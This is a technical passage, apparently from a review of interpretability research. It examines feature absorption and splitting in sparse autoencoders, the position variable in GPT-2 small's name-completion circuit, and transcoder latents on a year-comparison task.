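To count absorption systematically, Chanin and colleagues first had to allow for ordinary splitting. In one SAE at layer 0, for example, "starts with L" is divided between a latent for the lower-case letter and one for the capital. They detected such splits by training probes on a few latents at a time and checking whether an extra latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. They then collected the words on which the probe was correct but all of the letter's main latents were inactive. A word counted as a case of absorption if the latent with the largest ablation effect was at least 1.0 ahead of the next and had a similarity of more than 0.025 with the probe. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

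Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, and the rate rose with the number of latents and with sparsity. Later papers give comparable figures using a revised score from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for SAEs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports a rate of 0.49 for a standard SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Jin and colleagues report 0.19 for a similar SAE with an L0 of 100. They also found that the rate differed between models at that L0, with 0.15 in Llama-3-8B and less than 0.01 in Qwen3-8B.

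The original rate is probably an underestimate, because it misses words on which several latents share the letter's direction or the main latent is still weakly active. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has by then copied the letter to the end of the prompt and ablating anything at the word has little effect. The revised score works at every layer and counts partial absorption. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) similarly measures how much other latents contribute to the probe direction when the main ones fall short, and extends the test from letters to families of concepts. Scores of this kind describe where the dictionary puts a direction and do not involve the network's later layers.

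Even the original rate provides little evidence about the residual parts, since a latent can count as absorbing a letter only if it contains some of the probe direction. The relevant experiment, in which that direction was removed before ablation, tested only the word "short". Other absorbed words would probably behave the same way, but we are extrapolating from one example.

### Why sparsity favours absorption

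Chanin and colleagues also prove that a sparsity penalty rewards absorption whenever one feature occurs only together with another. Let f₁ be the parent ("starts with S") and f₂ the child ("short"), with perpendicular directions of length one. Consider a family of dictionaries in which a number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

| Latent | Encoder weights | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
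| General | f₁ − δf₂ | f₁ |
| Specific | f₂ | f₂ + δf₁ |

On an S word other than "short", the activation is f₁. The general latent has strength 1 and the specific latent 0, so the reconstruction is f₁. On "short", the activation is f₁ + f₂. The general latent then has strength 1 − δ and the specific latent 1, which gives

(1 − δ)f₁ + (f₂ + δf₁) = f₁ + f₂

The reconstruction is therefore perfect for every value of δ. If p₁₁ is the probability that both features occur and p₁₀ the probability that the parent occurs alone, the average L1 penalty is

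p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

which falls steadily as δ rises. At δ = 1 the general latent is inactive on "short", as latent 6510 is.

In the proof, the specific latent's decoder direction grows longer as δ increases, but many SAEs fix decoder directions at length one. With that constraint, the penalty on "short" is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls as δ goes from 0 to 1, but only from 2 to about 1.41. Under a TopK rule, partial absorption does not improve sparsity, because both latents remain active until δ reaches 1.

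Simulations agree with the proof. An SAE with four latents, trained on data containing four features, recovered all four when they occurred independently, but showed absorption when one feature occurred only alongside another. When the parent's strength varied slightly, absorption was partial. The general latent had a strength of 0.22 when both features were fully present and 1.00 when the parent was alone. A specific latent with a fixed direction cannot adjust the ratio of the two features, so the general latent stays weakly active to correct it. Some absorption remained even when the child occurred without its parent 5 per cent of the time.

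As δ rises, absorption makes the two decoder directions more similar and the encoder directions less similar. The base64 latents in the one-layer model showed the same pattern, so a similar process may have sharpened the boundaries between them. However, Chanin and colleagues caution that absorption may not be the only cause of such an asymmetry.

The proof assumes that "short" has its own direction in the activations, so it can't show that the narrow feature is unreal. The distortion is in how the dictionary divides f₁ between the latents, which leaves a gap in the general latent and adds a component to the specific one. Like the other sparsity arguments, the proof does not depend on what the later layers use.

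### What the spelling task cannot show

The right answer for "short" is the same as for "snake", so the difference between S words should not affect the answer of a model that is good at the task. It would have been surprising if the residual part had mattered. The experiment therefore confirms the weakness of ablation in a real model, but it isn't evidence that the network doesn't use the distinction elsewhere.

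The network must use the distinction between "short" and "snake" elsewhere, because it could hardly predict the next word after either without it. The score m would not detect this, because it compares only the logits of letters. Suppose we repeated the two ablations on a prompt that asked for the opposite of "short". If the effect survived the removal of the "starts with S" direction, we would know that the network used the residual part for this task. The latent would then be necessary for meaning even though it is redundant for spelling. A network may therefore use a child latent's distinction in one computation but not in another that reads the same vector.

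The split between upper-case and lower-case L latents is similar. The correct answer is "L" for both, so the spelling task gives the model no reason to separate them, but capitalisation helps predict ordinary text. The authors do not consider this split a problem for interpretability, since both latents are easy to identify. They object to absorption, because nobody would guess the exceptions it creates.

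### Changing the objective while the network stays the same

Two methods suggest that a gap in a latent doesn't persist when researchers change how they train the dictionary, and so isn't a fact about the network.

The first is the Matryoshka SAE of Bussmann and colleagues, named after nested Russian dolls. Its latents have a fixed order, and the loss adds up the reconstruction errors of several dictionaries, each made of the first m latents:

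loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + (auxiliary terms)

The experiments on Gemma-2-2B used m = 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct every input without the later latents. Suppose it contains the general latent from the proof but not the specific one. It then reconstructs "short" as (1 − δ)f₁ instead of f₁ + f₂, with a squared error of 1 + δ². Absorption now adds δ² to the loss each time the word occurs, which works against the saving in sparsity.

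At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard Batch TopK SAE, which fixes the average number of active latents across a batch of inputs. Capturing each first letter took about three latents in the standard SAE and one in the Matryoshka SAE. But the Matryoshka SAE's reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70 per cent of the variance instead of 72.

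Bussmann and colleagues also studied a four-layer model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, this parent latent was inactive on "Lily", which had its own child latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a parent latent that stayed active on "Lily".

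The second method is C²R, from Jin and colleagues, which adds a penalty to an existing SAE's loss. For each latent, it finds the latent with the most similar decoder direction and charges the pair

ρ² × (‖z₁‖ + ‖z₂‖)

where ρ is the cosine similarity of the two directions (or zero if this is negative), and ‖z‖ is the square root of the sum of a latent's squared activations over a batch. Take a batch with ten S words, one of which is "short". Without absorption, the norms add up to √10 + 1, or about 4.16. With full absorption and decoder directions of length one, they add up to √9 + √2, about 4.41. The L1 penalty has the opposite preference, since it falls from 11 to 10.41. The factor ρ² then widens the gap, because it is 0 when the directions are perpendicular and 0.5 under full absorption. In this example, most of the pressure comes from that factor.

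As Jin and colleagues raised the strength of this penalty from 0.1 to 5, the absorption rate fell from 0.19 to 0.06. Over the same range, the model's output stayed equally close to the original when they replaced its activations with the SAE's reconstruction. The network was the same throughout, so the number of exceptions a letter's latent has depends on the SAE's training as well as the network. The evidence on splitting is weaker. At an L0 of 100, the standard SAE used about 1.10 latents per letter and the C²R version 1.04, a difference of one or two latents over the whole alphabet, and the confidence intervals overlap.

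### Scores on causal benchmarks

A dictionary could have less absorption without describing the network any better, so Jin and colleagues report two tests from SAEBench that they describe as downstream causal interventions. The comparison includes OrtSAE, which penalises similar decoder directions without C²R's weighting by activation. The KL score measures how well the reconstruction preserves the model's output. A score of 1 means perfect preservation, and 0 means the reconstruction does no better than setting the activations to zero.

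| SAE (Gemma-2-2B, layer 12, L0 of 100) | Absorption rate | KL score | Spurious correlation removal | Targeted probe perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch TopK | 0.191 | 0.962 | 0.035 | 0.0045 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.962 | 0.086 | 0.0061 |
| Batch TopK with C²R | 0.066 | 0.963 | 0.105 | 0.0226 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.960 | 0.117 | 0.0370 |

Among these four SAEs, those with less absorption do better on both tests. However, both tests measure how ablating latents affects a probe that the experimenter trained, not how it affects later parts of the model. As Karvonen and colleagues explain, the tests need only the SAE and stored activations. In spurious correlation removal, the experimenter trains a classifier on biased data, for example to recognise professions when profession and gender are correlated, then ablates a small set of gender latents and checks whether the classifier gets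 better at recognising professions. Targeted probe perturbation ablates the latents for one class and checks whether the probe for that class becomes less accurate while other probes do not.

The tests also tend to favour broad latents. If a dictionary spreads gender over 60 latents, ablating 20 of them leaves much of it in place, whether or not the network distinguishes between the 60. Karvonen and colleagues checked whether the number of ablated latents explained why larger dictionaries usually did worse at removing spurious correlations. The decline persisted when they ablated other numbers of latents, which suggests that large standard dictionaries do isolate the concepts less well. But the network could still use the distinctions between a concept's latents even if the dictionary isolates that concept poorly.

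A third benchmark, RAVEL, does run the network. It transfers some latents' values from one word to another, say from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and tests whether the model's output then puts Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. Karvonen and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs scored best on it, at least at the usual levels of sparsity. Jin and colleagues found that C²R scored about the same as the standard SAE, even though it had cut absorption by two thirds, so reducing absorption doesn't reliably improve control over the model. RAVEL is in effect a swap test between two entities, and it doesn't compare the siblings of a split latent.

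### Whether a new objective discards real distinctions

Bussmann and colleagues conclude that absorption and similar failures are artefacts of short-sighted training objectives. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also argues that only the reconstruction term in an SAE's loss is directly tied to the model's behaviour. It adds that when a punctuation latent splits into separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks, the general category that is lost may be the one the model uses.

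It may be, but changing the objective can't settle this. The Matryoshka loss itself favours broad latents, and the investigator chooses the sizes of the nested dictionaries. C²R penalises latents with similar directions, but on the Anthropic conjecture, real features with similar effects also have similar directions. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may suppress distinct features with moderately aligned directions. They also count low similarity between decoder directions as a sign that latents are atomic, which assumes much of what is in dispute.

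Some results suggest that a stronger penalty loses information the model needs. When Jin and colleagues doubled the penalty from 5 to 10, absorption fell further, to 0.04, but the KL score dropped from 0.963 to 0.952. When they applied the penalty to all pairs of latents instead of nearest neighbours, absorption fell to 0.03 and the KL score to 0.944. The KL score shows no such loss at the recommended setting, but an average over ordinary text is an insensitive test. A distinction that matters on one token in 10,000, and improves the prediction there by one nat, changes the average loss by only 0.0001 nats.

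Matryoshka dictionaries could still make the missing experiment easier. If the general latent stays active on "short", the specific latent no longer needs to contain the "starts with S" direction, so ablating the specific latent removes little besides what is specific to "short". This would be close to replacing the child with its parent. An experimenter could ablate the specific latent on spelling prompts, where the effect should be small, and on prompts about the word's meaning, where a large effect would show that the network uses what is specific to "short".

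## A name-completion task, where one binary variable splits into many latents

Chanin and colleagues measured how latents affect a model's answer, but not the steps by which the model reaches it. For another simple task, name completion, researchers have worked out many of these steps and know which variables one part of the network passes to the next. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda used those variables to judge SAEs in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024; revised version at ICLR 2025). One of the variables has only two values, but their SAEs split it among ten or more latents.

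### How GPT-2 small chooses the name

The task, indirect object identification, is to supply the next word in a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", because John is the one giving. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI, does this. The model gave the indirect object ("Mary") a higher logit than the repeated name ("John") in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 sentences. The average difference between the two logits, the usual measure of performance on the task, was 3.56.

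Attention heads do most of the computation in this task. A head computes a query vector at the current token and a key vector at each token up to that point. The dot product of the query with a key, divided by a constant, is the attention score for that key's token, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The head then adds up information from the tokens in proportion to their weights and writes the result at the current token. The query therefore only sets how much the head takes from each token.

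Wang and colleagues traced the computation backwards from the output. They replaced a head's output, along chosen paths only, with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and recorded how far the logit difference fell. This led them to a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes, three of which carry out the main steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that the name has already occurred.
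2. At the final "to", S-inhibition heads (S is for "subject") collect this signal and pass it to the queries of the name mover heads.
3. The name mover heads attend to the earlier names and copy what they attend to. The signal in their queries lowers their attention to "John", so they mostly copy "Mary".

The account is incomplete, since the circuit failed the paper's hardest tests. Some backup heads also copy the name only when experimenters disable the usual name-mover heads, so ablating a single head can give misleading results.

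The signal that reaches the name movers identifies John by name and by position. Position is a binary variable that indicates whether the repeated name was the first or second of the two names that open the sentence.

### A dictionary built from the known variables

Makelov and colleagues described each prompt by three attributes: the indirect object, the repeated name and the position. With 216 names, there are 216 × 215 × 2 = 92,880 combinations. At each location in the circuit, they approximated the activation vector a as

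a ≈ ā + u(indirect object) + u(repeated name) + u(position)

where ā is the average activation over all prompts, and each u is the average over prompts with that value of the attribute, minus ā. The result is a supervised dictionary, so called because the investigators supply the labels. It has 434 vectors, and three of them are active on any prompt.

The dictionary makes it simple to change the position by subtracting the vector for one value and adding the vector for the other. The researchers compared the model's next token after this edit with its next token after they pasted in the activation from a real prompt that had the other value. Because of the backup heads, they edited whole groups of heads with the same role. In the 2024 version, the two tokens agreed more than 80 per cent of the time for every attribute and group. The comparison was uninformative for the repeated name, since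 the model's answer often agreed even without an edit.

For position, this amounts to a swap test between the variable's two values, and in one head we can also see how the network reads the difference. L10H0 (head 0 of layer 10) is a name mover with 64-dimensional queries and keys. If we write both as sums of supervised vectors, its attention score is a sum of products:

q·k/√64 ≈ Σ (query vector i)·(key vector j)/8

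Most of these products are close to zero. The large ones match a repeated name in the query with the same name in the key, position with position, and indirect object with indirect object. The indirect-object products are negative in L10H0, so the head lowers its attention to both names and depends on position alone to tell them apart. The evidence for position is close to grade 4, because the swap has the expected effect and an identified component reads the difference.

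### SAEs against the yardstick

Some SAEs were trained on activations from the task's own prompts and others on activations from web text. Both kinds were compared with the supervised dictionary on three tests.

The first test measures how well a dictionary approximates the activations. The experimenter replaces the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and checks whether the logit difference is preserved. Then the experimenter keeps the average activation and the reconstruction error but removes everything the dictionary captured. If the dictionary has captured what matters, performance should fall as far as it does with the average alone. The supervised dictionary did well on both parts. The task SAEs did less well, though most recovered over 80 per cent of the logit difference that is lost when the average replaces the activations. The web-text SAEs were clearly worse.

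The second test, sparse control, measures how well an experimenter can edit an attribute by changing a few latents. A greedy algorithm compares the latents active on the original prompt with those active on a prompt where the attribute has changed. It then removes or adds at most k latents to bring the activation as close as possible to the target. With k = 2, it can exchange one latent for another, as a supervised edit does. The test also measures how much of the reconstruction the removed latents accounted for. Without this check, a dictionary with a separate latent for each of the 92,880 combinations would score very well even though every edit would overwrite the whole activation.

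Standard task SAEs with an L1 penalty were much worse than the supervised dictionary at this. In the revised paper, TopK SAEs with three active latents were competitive with the dictionary, as were gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. SAEs with decoder directions frozen at their random starting values did much worse than ordinary task SAEs, so the test results depend on what the decoder has learned. With the web-text SAEs, an edit often had to change 32 or more latents to have a noticeable effect.

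The third test is whether a latent's interpretation fits its causal role. Each latent was assigned the description that best matched the prompts on which it was active. The candidates included names, positions, genders, intersections of these, and unions of up to ten values (30 for the web-text SAEs). A good match is easy to find and proves little about causes. For example, *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes an SAE trained on 2,000 prompts for this task that had, for each of 16 names, a latent that was strongly active when the name was the indirect object and only weakly active when it was the repeated name. The paper notes that these latents would already count as features for the indirect object by the usual correlational standard.

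Makelov and colleagues therefore intervened on the latents with good descriptions. When they kept only latents with an F1 score of at least 0.6, the model often retained much of its performance, and removing those latents caused much of the performance loss that removing all the task information would cause. Editing an attribute through its best-matching latents worked nearly as well as letting the algorithm select latents without this restriction, at least for the task SAEs.

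These results are encouraging for SAEs, but they are not evidence against splitting, because a dictionary can pass the control test while dividing the variable very finely. The test chooses latents separately for each prompt. If a dictionary has ten latents for one value of position and only one is active at a time, swapping that one for a latent of the other value works as well as if position had only two latents in all.

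### The divided position variable

In the queries of L10H0, the task SAEs split position this way into many latents, often ten or more. Each latent was active on a small subset of the prompts with one position value. The subsets mostly did not overlap, and the authors could find no clear meaning in them. The published list of candidate descriptions covers names, genders and positions but not the objects and places that also varied between prompts, so some latents may have combined position with one of those. Such a latent would be a composite of co-occurring features, some of which may be irrelevant to the task. For example, the object that John hands over does not affect who receives it.

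The latents that split the binary variable could have represented other variables instead. L10H0's queries also contain the indirect object and the repeated name, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. The SAEs trained on these queries had 1,024 to 8,192 latents and a wide range of sparsity penalties. In the best cases, about 85 per cent of names had a latent that tracked them as the indirect object (F1 of at least 0.5), but no more than 22 of the 216 names had one that tracked them as the repeated name. So the SAEs split a binary variable while largely missing individual values of another variable that affects the head.

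This neglect seems to depend partly on the length of the vectors. In the supervised dictionary, the vectors for the indirect object are slightly longer than those for the repeated name. Subtracting a growing fraction of the indirect-object vectors from the activations and retraining the SAEs made latents for repeated names more common. This changed the two attributes' contribution to the reconstruction error, but not how the network used them.

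One possible explanation for the splitting is overfitting, meaning that the SAE fitted accidents of its training run. But the position latents were more similar than chance would predict, both across SAEs with different random seeds and across SAEs trained on different datasets. The paper concludes that overfitting to randomness could not be the only cause.

This conclusion is reasonable but weak. The paper does not specify its similarity measure or baseline. All latents for one position value should share that value's direction, so two dictionaries' latents could be more alike than random directions even if the dictionaries divided the prompts in unrelated ways. A better baseline would keep the shared direction in each latent and randomise the rest. *HiPACE* (2026), a study of absorption, similarly recommends comparing real families of latents with matched or randomised groupings, and using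 interventions to test whether the families affect behaviour.

### Two clusters and a thousand latents

To show that more data would not necessarily prevent over-splitting, Makelov and colleagues built a toy model with no finer structure to find. Each data point is

x = ±μ + n

where μ is a fixed vector of length 2 in 100 dimensions, the sign is a coin flip, and n is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every direction. The data form two round clouds, which a classifier can separate with over 95 per cent accuracy. The obvious dictionary has two latents, one pointing along μ and the other along −μ. When the authors trained an SAE with only two latents, it found roughly this solution for L1 penalties λ between 1 and 3.

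They then built a dictionary with 1,000 latents, without training, for comparison. They drew its encoder vectors at random from the same two clouds, scaled them down, used the same directions for the decoder, and set a threshold that kept most latents inactive on any given input. This random dictionary had a lower total loss than the two-latent dictionary at every penalty they compared, up to about 7, where the two-latent dictionary was almost always inactive. Limited data can't explain this result, because the random dictionary's construction doesn't depend on a training sample. When they trained SAEs with many latents on these data, the SAEs also learned to use many of them.

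The reason is the noise. The average squared length of x is 4 + 100 = 104. A dictionary that writes only along μ can remove at most 4 + 1 = 5 of this on average, leaving an error of 99. With 1,000 random directions, some will align well with the noise in any given input. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 along each direction, so its largest value across the 1,000 is typically about 3.2. Using that one latent removes about 10 from the squared error, twice as much as the direction that separates the clusters.

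The sparsity penalty does not reverse this. If an input extends a distance c along a latent's direction, the best strength for the latent is c − λ/2, which lowers the loss by (c − λ/2)². With λ = 2, the best of the random latents lowers the loss by about 5, while the two-latent dictionary lowers it by 1.9 on average. A real encoder cannot select the best latent directly, but its threshold has a similar effect because it allows only well-aligned latents to become active.

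The random latents also resemble the position latents in L10H0. Because they are drawn from the clouds, each contains a little of μ or −μ. At the largest encoder scale allowed, a latent is active on roughly 3 per cent of the points in its own cloud and 0.4 per cent of those in the other. An investigator would see many latents that each mark a small part of one cluster, and would fail to find what the points in each part have in common. Even two independently drawn dictionaries would be slightly more similar than chance, since latents from the same cloud have an average cosine similarity of about 0.04 rather than zero.

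Unlike absorption, this kind of splitting does not require a narrow feature. The toy model shows that unstructured variation is enough to cause splitting, but not that it caused the splitting in L10H0. Real queries vary more in some directions than in others, and some of the variation comes from the names and other words in the prompt.

### Whether the head needs the finer pieces

The supervised dictionary has one vector for each value of position, and swapping them controls the model's answer in most cases. But the swap leaves the rest of the query in place, including anything that distinguishes the split latents. The approximation test is more informative because it replaces the query with a sum of only the average, the two names and the position. The dictionary's success there means the name movers can mostly perform their function on this task without the finer distinctions between latents,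 unless those distinctions consist of information about the names.

Another experiment addresses that exception with a second supervised dictionary, which has separate vectors for a name in the first and second positions, so position can have a different effect for each name. In the name movers' queries, the original dictionary's reconstructions explained 96 per cent of the variance in the second dictionary's reconstructions. The difference between a name's two vectors also tended to point along the original position direction. Position therefore seems mostly to add a similar effect whatever the name is, though the remaining 4 per cent of the variance could still affect later computation.

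We can conclude that further splits of position are not needed for choosing the name, which is weaker than the claim that the head ignores them. The authors did not swap two latents for the same position value. In this case the test would be unusually simple, because a query affects the rest of the network only through its dot products with keys. If u₁ and u₂ are the two latents' decoder directions, and k_IO and k_S are the keys at the indirect object and the first occurrence of the repeated name, exchanging the latents at strength h changes the gap between the two attention scores by

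h(u₁ − u₂)·(k_IO − k_S)/8

If this were close to zero for all the position latents with the same value, the distinction between them would not affect the head's choice between the names. Checking the keys of other tokens, in both ordinary text and the task's prompts, would test whether the same holds for the head's other behavior. A comparable check would be far harder for a latent in the residual stream, because every later layer can read it.

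Makelov and colleagues caution that over-splitting does not necessarily mean the SAE has failed, because an optimal sparse description of the model's internal states may not include a binary attribute. This is a fair defence of the SAE as a compression method. But if the best description of L10H0's queries divides position into ten pieces while the head responds only to its two values, the number of latents reflects the structure of the activations, not how many values the head distinguishes.

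The more serious objection is that the benchmark contains only variables the investigators already knew. The authors compare this risk to "judging a fish by its ability to climb a tree" in the 2024 version, and acknowledge that other sets of variables might fit the computation equally well. For example, a dictionary might represent a name as a vector for its usual gender plus a small correction, or as the sum of vectors for two overlapping groups of names. Either could allow good control of the model even if no single latent matched a supervised vector. The authors think their SAEs most resemble the second arrangement.

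One of their latents shows how a grouping that looks arbitrary on the task can make sense elsewhere. On the task, the best description of this latent, from a web-text SAE on the output of another name mover, was a union of 23 names, including Elijah, Eric and Emily but also Leo and Keith. On web text, it was active just before words beginning with "E" and raised the logits of such words. The position latents in L10H0 might also have a meaning that is hard to see in the task's few sentence templates. The tests of the supervised dictionary limit how much that meaning could affect the choice between two names, but they don't limit its possible effects in other text.

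*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to other models and tasks. It compared how well different methods isolate a known variable by transferring the variable's supposed representation from one prompt to another and checking whether the output changed as predicted. One variable was the position of the correct answer in multiple-choice science questions. In Gemma-2-2B, averaged over layers, the output changed as predicted 76 per cent of the time for directions trained to match the variable, 63 per cent for a selection of ordinary neurons and 54 per cent for a selection of SAE latents. Splitting alone need not have lowered the SAE score, because the selection could include any number of latents, so a method that found all the latents that a variable had split into could transfer them together. The result is evidence that these SAEs did not isolate the variable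 well, but it leaves open whether the model uses the distinctions between the latents that represent it.

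## Transcoders on year comparison and on the absolute value function

The SAEs in the name-completion study were trained to reconstruct the whole query, including variation that made little difference to the attention head. A transcoder is instead trained to predict the output of a layer, usually an MLP, from the layer's input, so a latent for variation that doesn't affect the output doesn't improve the prediction. This seems to make transcoders a better test of splitting, but not a conclusive one, because their loss also contains a sparsity penalty, which can produce narrow latents that correspond to nothing in the layer.

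### How a transcoder works

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use a transcoder that is itself an MLP, with one wide hidden layer of latents:

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

Here x is the input to the original MLP, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As in an SAE, each latent has an encoder vector e (a row of W_enc) and a decoder vector d (a column of W_dec). Training minimises

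loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z(x)‖₁

An SAE with the same architecture would be trained to reconstruct its own input instead of MLP(x). By the usual standards, transcoders do about as well as SAEs. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, the researchers could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder latents and 38 of 50 SAE latents. Across three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders preserved the model's predictions at least as well as SAEs at the same sparsity, although the researchers had tuned the learning rate only on transcoders.

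There is also some direct evidence that the new target helps. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. The MLP's output is then a sum of eight known vectors, which is the structure an SAE assumes. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer, each with 8,192 latents and an L0 of 8, and found the closest decoder vector to each neuron's true output vector. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, compared with about 0.24 for random vectors. The transcoder also did better at other sparsity levels and with Matryoshka training. However, both dictionaries had the right number of latents, so the experiment doesn't show what a transcoder does when it has more than it needs, and even 0.709 is far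 from exact recovery.

### Reading connections from the weights

Transcoders are mainly meant to make connections between latents easier to analyse. If an MLP lies between two SAE latents, the effect of the earlier one on the later one depends on which neurons are active, so an experimenter can measure it only for particular inputs. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a latent for Polish surnames that activates a later latent on one prompt. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later latent.

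A transcoder removes this difficulty by replacing the MLP. Suppose that a later latent has the encoder vector e′. Ignoring its bias, and assuming that it is active, its activation is e′·x, where x is the residual stream at that point. The residual stream is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, and an earlier MLP's output is approximately the sum of its transcoder's decoder vectors, each multiplied by its latent's activation. The direct contribution of an earlier latent i is therefore

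zᵢ(x) × (dᵢ · e′)

The activation zᵢ(x) depends on the input, while the product dᵢ · e′ is fixed once the transcoder is trained. Contributions through an attention head have a similar form if we treat the head's attention weights as given. The method therefore leaves out any effect a latent has by changing where a head attends.

This factorisation is well suited to comparing siblings. Swapping one sibling for the other at strength h changes the later latent's input by h(d₁ − d₂)·e′. An investigator could calculate this change for every later latent to find which ones distinguish the siblings.

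One of the paper's case studies comes close to doing so. The researchers tried to work out what a latent in layer 8 of GPT-2 small did without seeing any text that activated it. They traced part of its input to a latent in layer 6, then looked for the layer 0 latents with the largest fixed connections to that one. Two of these responded to Eastern European surnames such as those ending in "kowski" and to English surnames such as "Hawkins". They concluded that the layer 6 latent represented surnames in general, and that the layer 8 latent was active on semicolons in citations such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", which proved correct.

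Here a later latent apparently treats two narrower ones alike. The origin of a surname doesn't matter for recognising a citation, although it may well matter elsewhere in the model. However, the finding is qualitative, since both connections could be large and still differ, and the later latent is itself a product of transcoder training. A fixed connection may also link two latents that are never active on the same text, and so not affect the model's behaviour.

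### Years in GPT-2 small

Dunefsky and colleagues also applied transcoders to a task with a known circuit. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 small should predict a two-digit number greater than 37. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had already found that the MLP in layer 10 is important for this task. Some of its neurons lower the logits of years before the starting year and raise those of later years.

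The researchers ran a transcoder for this MLP on 100 prompts that differed only in the starting year and selected the latents whose activations varied most. These latents received information from earlier two-digit-number latents through an attention head in layer 9, as expected from the original study. The fixed connections alone also led to two-digit numbers, even though these make up only 100 of the model's roughly 50,000 tokens.

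For each latent, they calculated two scores for every number from 00 to 99. The first measures how strongly that number would activate the latent as the starting year. The second, direct logit attribution, measures how much the latent raises the logit of that number as the end year. The three latents with the most variable activations each respond most to starting years near which their effect on the logits changes sign, lowering the logits of earlier end years and raising those of later ones. For instance, a latent for starting years in the late thirties would lower the logits of numbers up to the thirties and raise those from the forties on.

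The transcoder gives a shorter description of the layer than the layer's neurons do. The researchers took the 100 latents and 100 neurons with the most variable activations, kept only the top k of each, and measured the probability of valid end years minus that of invalid ones. The latents did better when k was below 24. A handful of latents recovered most of the original model's performance, and it took many more neurons to reach the same level.

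Adding the 24th latent made performance drop sharply. This latent raises the logits of all end years by about the same amount, which the paper suggests may explain the drop. This explanation seems incomplete, because adding a constant to the logits of all years leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. The drop might instead come from the latent's effect on the next layer, or from layer normalisation, which shrinks the other latents' contributions when one is large. In either case, the latent's direct effect on the logits poorly predicts its total effect.

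The range latents clearly have different output effects. Replacing a latent for early starting years with one for late starting years should shift the predicted end year, although the researchers did not run this swap. This evidence is also better than that from the SAE latents for "the", because the transcoder is trained to predict the MLP's output. To the extent that the transcoder is accurate, a difference between two decoder vectors reflects a difference in what the MLP outputs on those inputs.

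The result supports the claim that GPT-2's MLP uses the starting year, but not the claim that it divides starting years into these ranges. A latent that activates with constant strength over a range of starting years will write roughly the MLP's average output over that range, wherever its boundaries lie. Latents would therefore have sensible effects whether the century was divided at 1740 and 1760 or at 1750 and 1770. For much the same reason, fitting vocabularies did not establish separate features for "the" in different subjects.

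### Narrower latents for the same task

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, repeated the exercise with a much larger dictionary. It used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each latent reads the input of one MLP and has a separate decoder vector for the output of that MLP and of every later one. The dictionary for GPT-2 small had 49,152 latents in each of the 12 layers. An attribution graph traces the contributions between latents on one prompt, and the researchers built one for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" to choose which latents to study. They then measured how the most influential latents affected the logits of all end years for about 100 starting years.

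| Latent | Starting years for which it contributes | Effect on end years |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | Largely independent of the starting year | Raises those above 12, especially above 60 |
| 461858 | 06 to 14 | Raises those from about 10 to 30, lowers later ones |
| 349410 | 11 only | Raises those around 11 |
| 402486 | Below 27 | Raises those in the same low range, lowers later ones |
| 399423 | Odd numbers | Raises even numbers, lowers odd ones |

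A few of these effects are odd for a circuit that compares years. Latent 425104 would raise 62 even if the war began in 1790, and latent 402486 favours small numbers when the task requires larger ones. The neurons that Hanna and colleagues described depend more regularly on the starting year. Goodfire says the latents with very narrow ranges look more like entries in a lookup table, and suggests that other prompts would reveal many more latents like 461858, each covering its own small range.

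Some of this has reasonable explanations. Most wars last less than a few decades, so a latent that favours end years from 1710 to 1730 for a war that began in 1711 could be making a useful prediction, even though it does more than compare two numbers. The selection method also favours narrow latents, because it picks those that are influential when the starting year is 11. It would include a latent for 1711 alone but not one for 1764 alone.

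The labels in the table are also less reliable than they look. On general text, latent 349410 is active before many different numbers under 30, including in timestamps and forum posts, even when the preceding number isn't 11. It therefore looks specific partly because of the template. Goodfire found several such mismatches and could not explain them. One possibility it raises is that direct logit attribution measures each latent in isolation and may not transfer well to latents with several decoder vectors.

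Swapping latent 349410 with a latent for a neighbouring year would show whether the difference between their decoder vectors affects the output. It would not show whether anything in GPT-2's original MLPs responds specifically to 1711, because the transcoder could have introduced that special case.

### A latent for one data point

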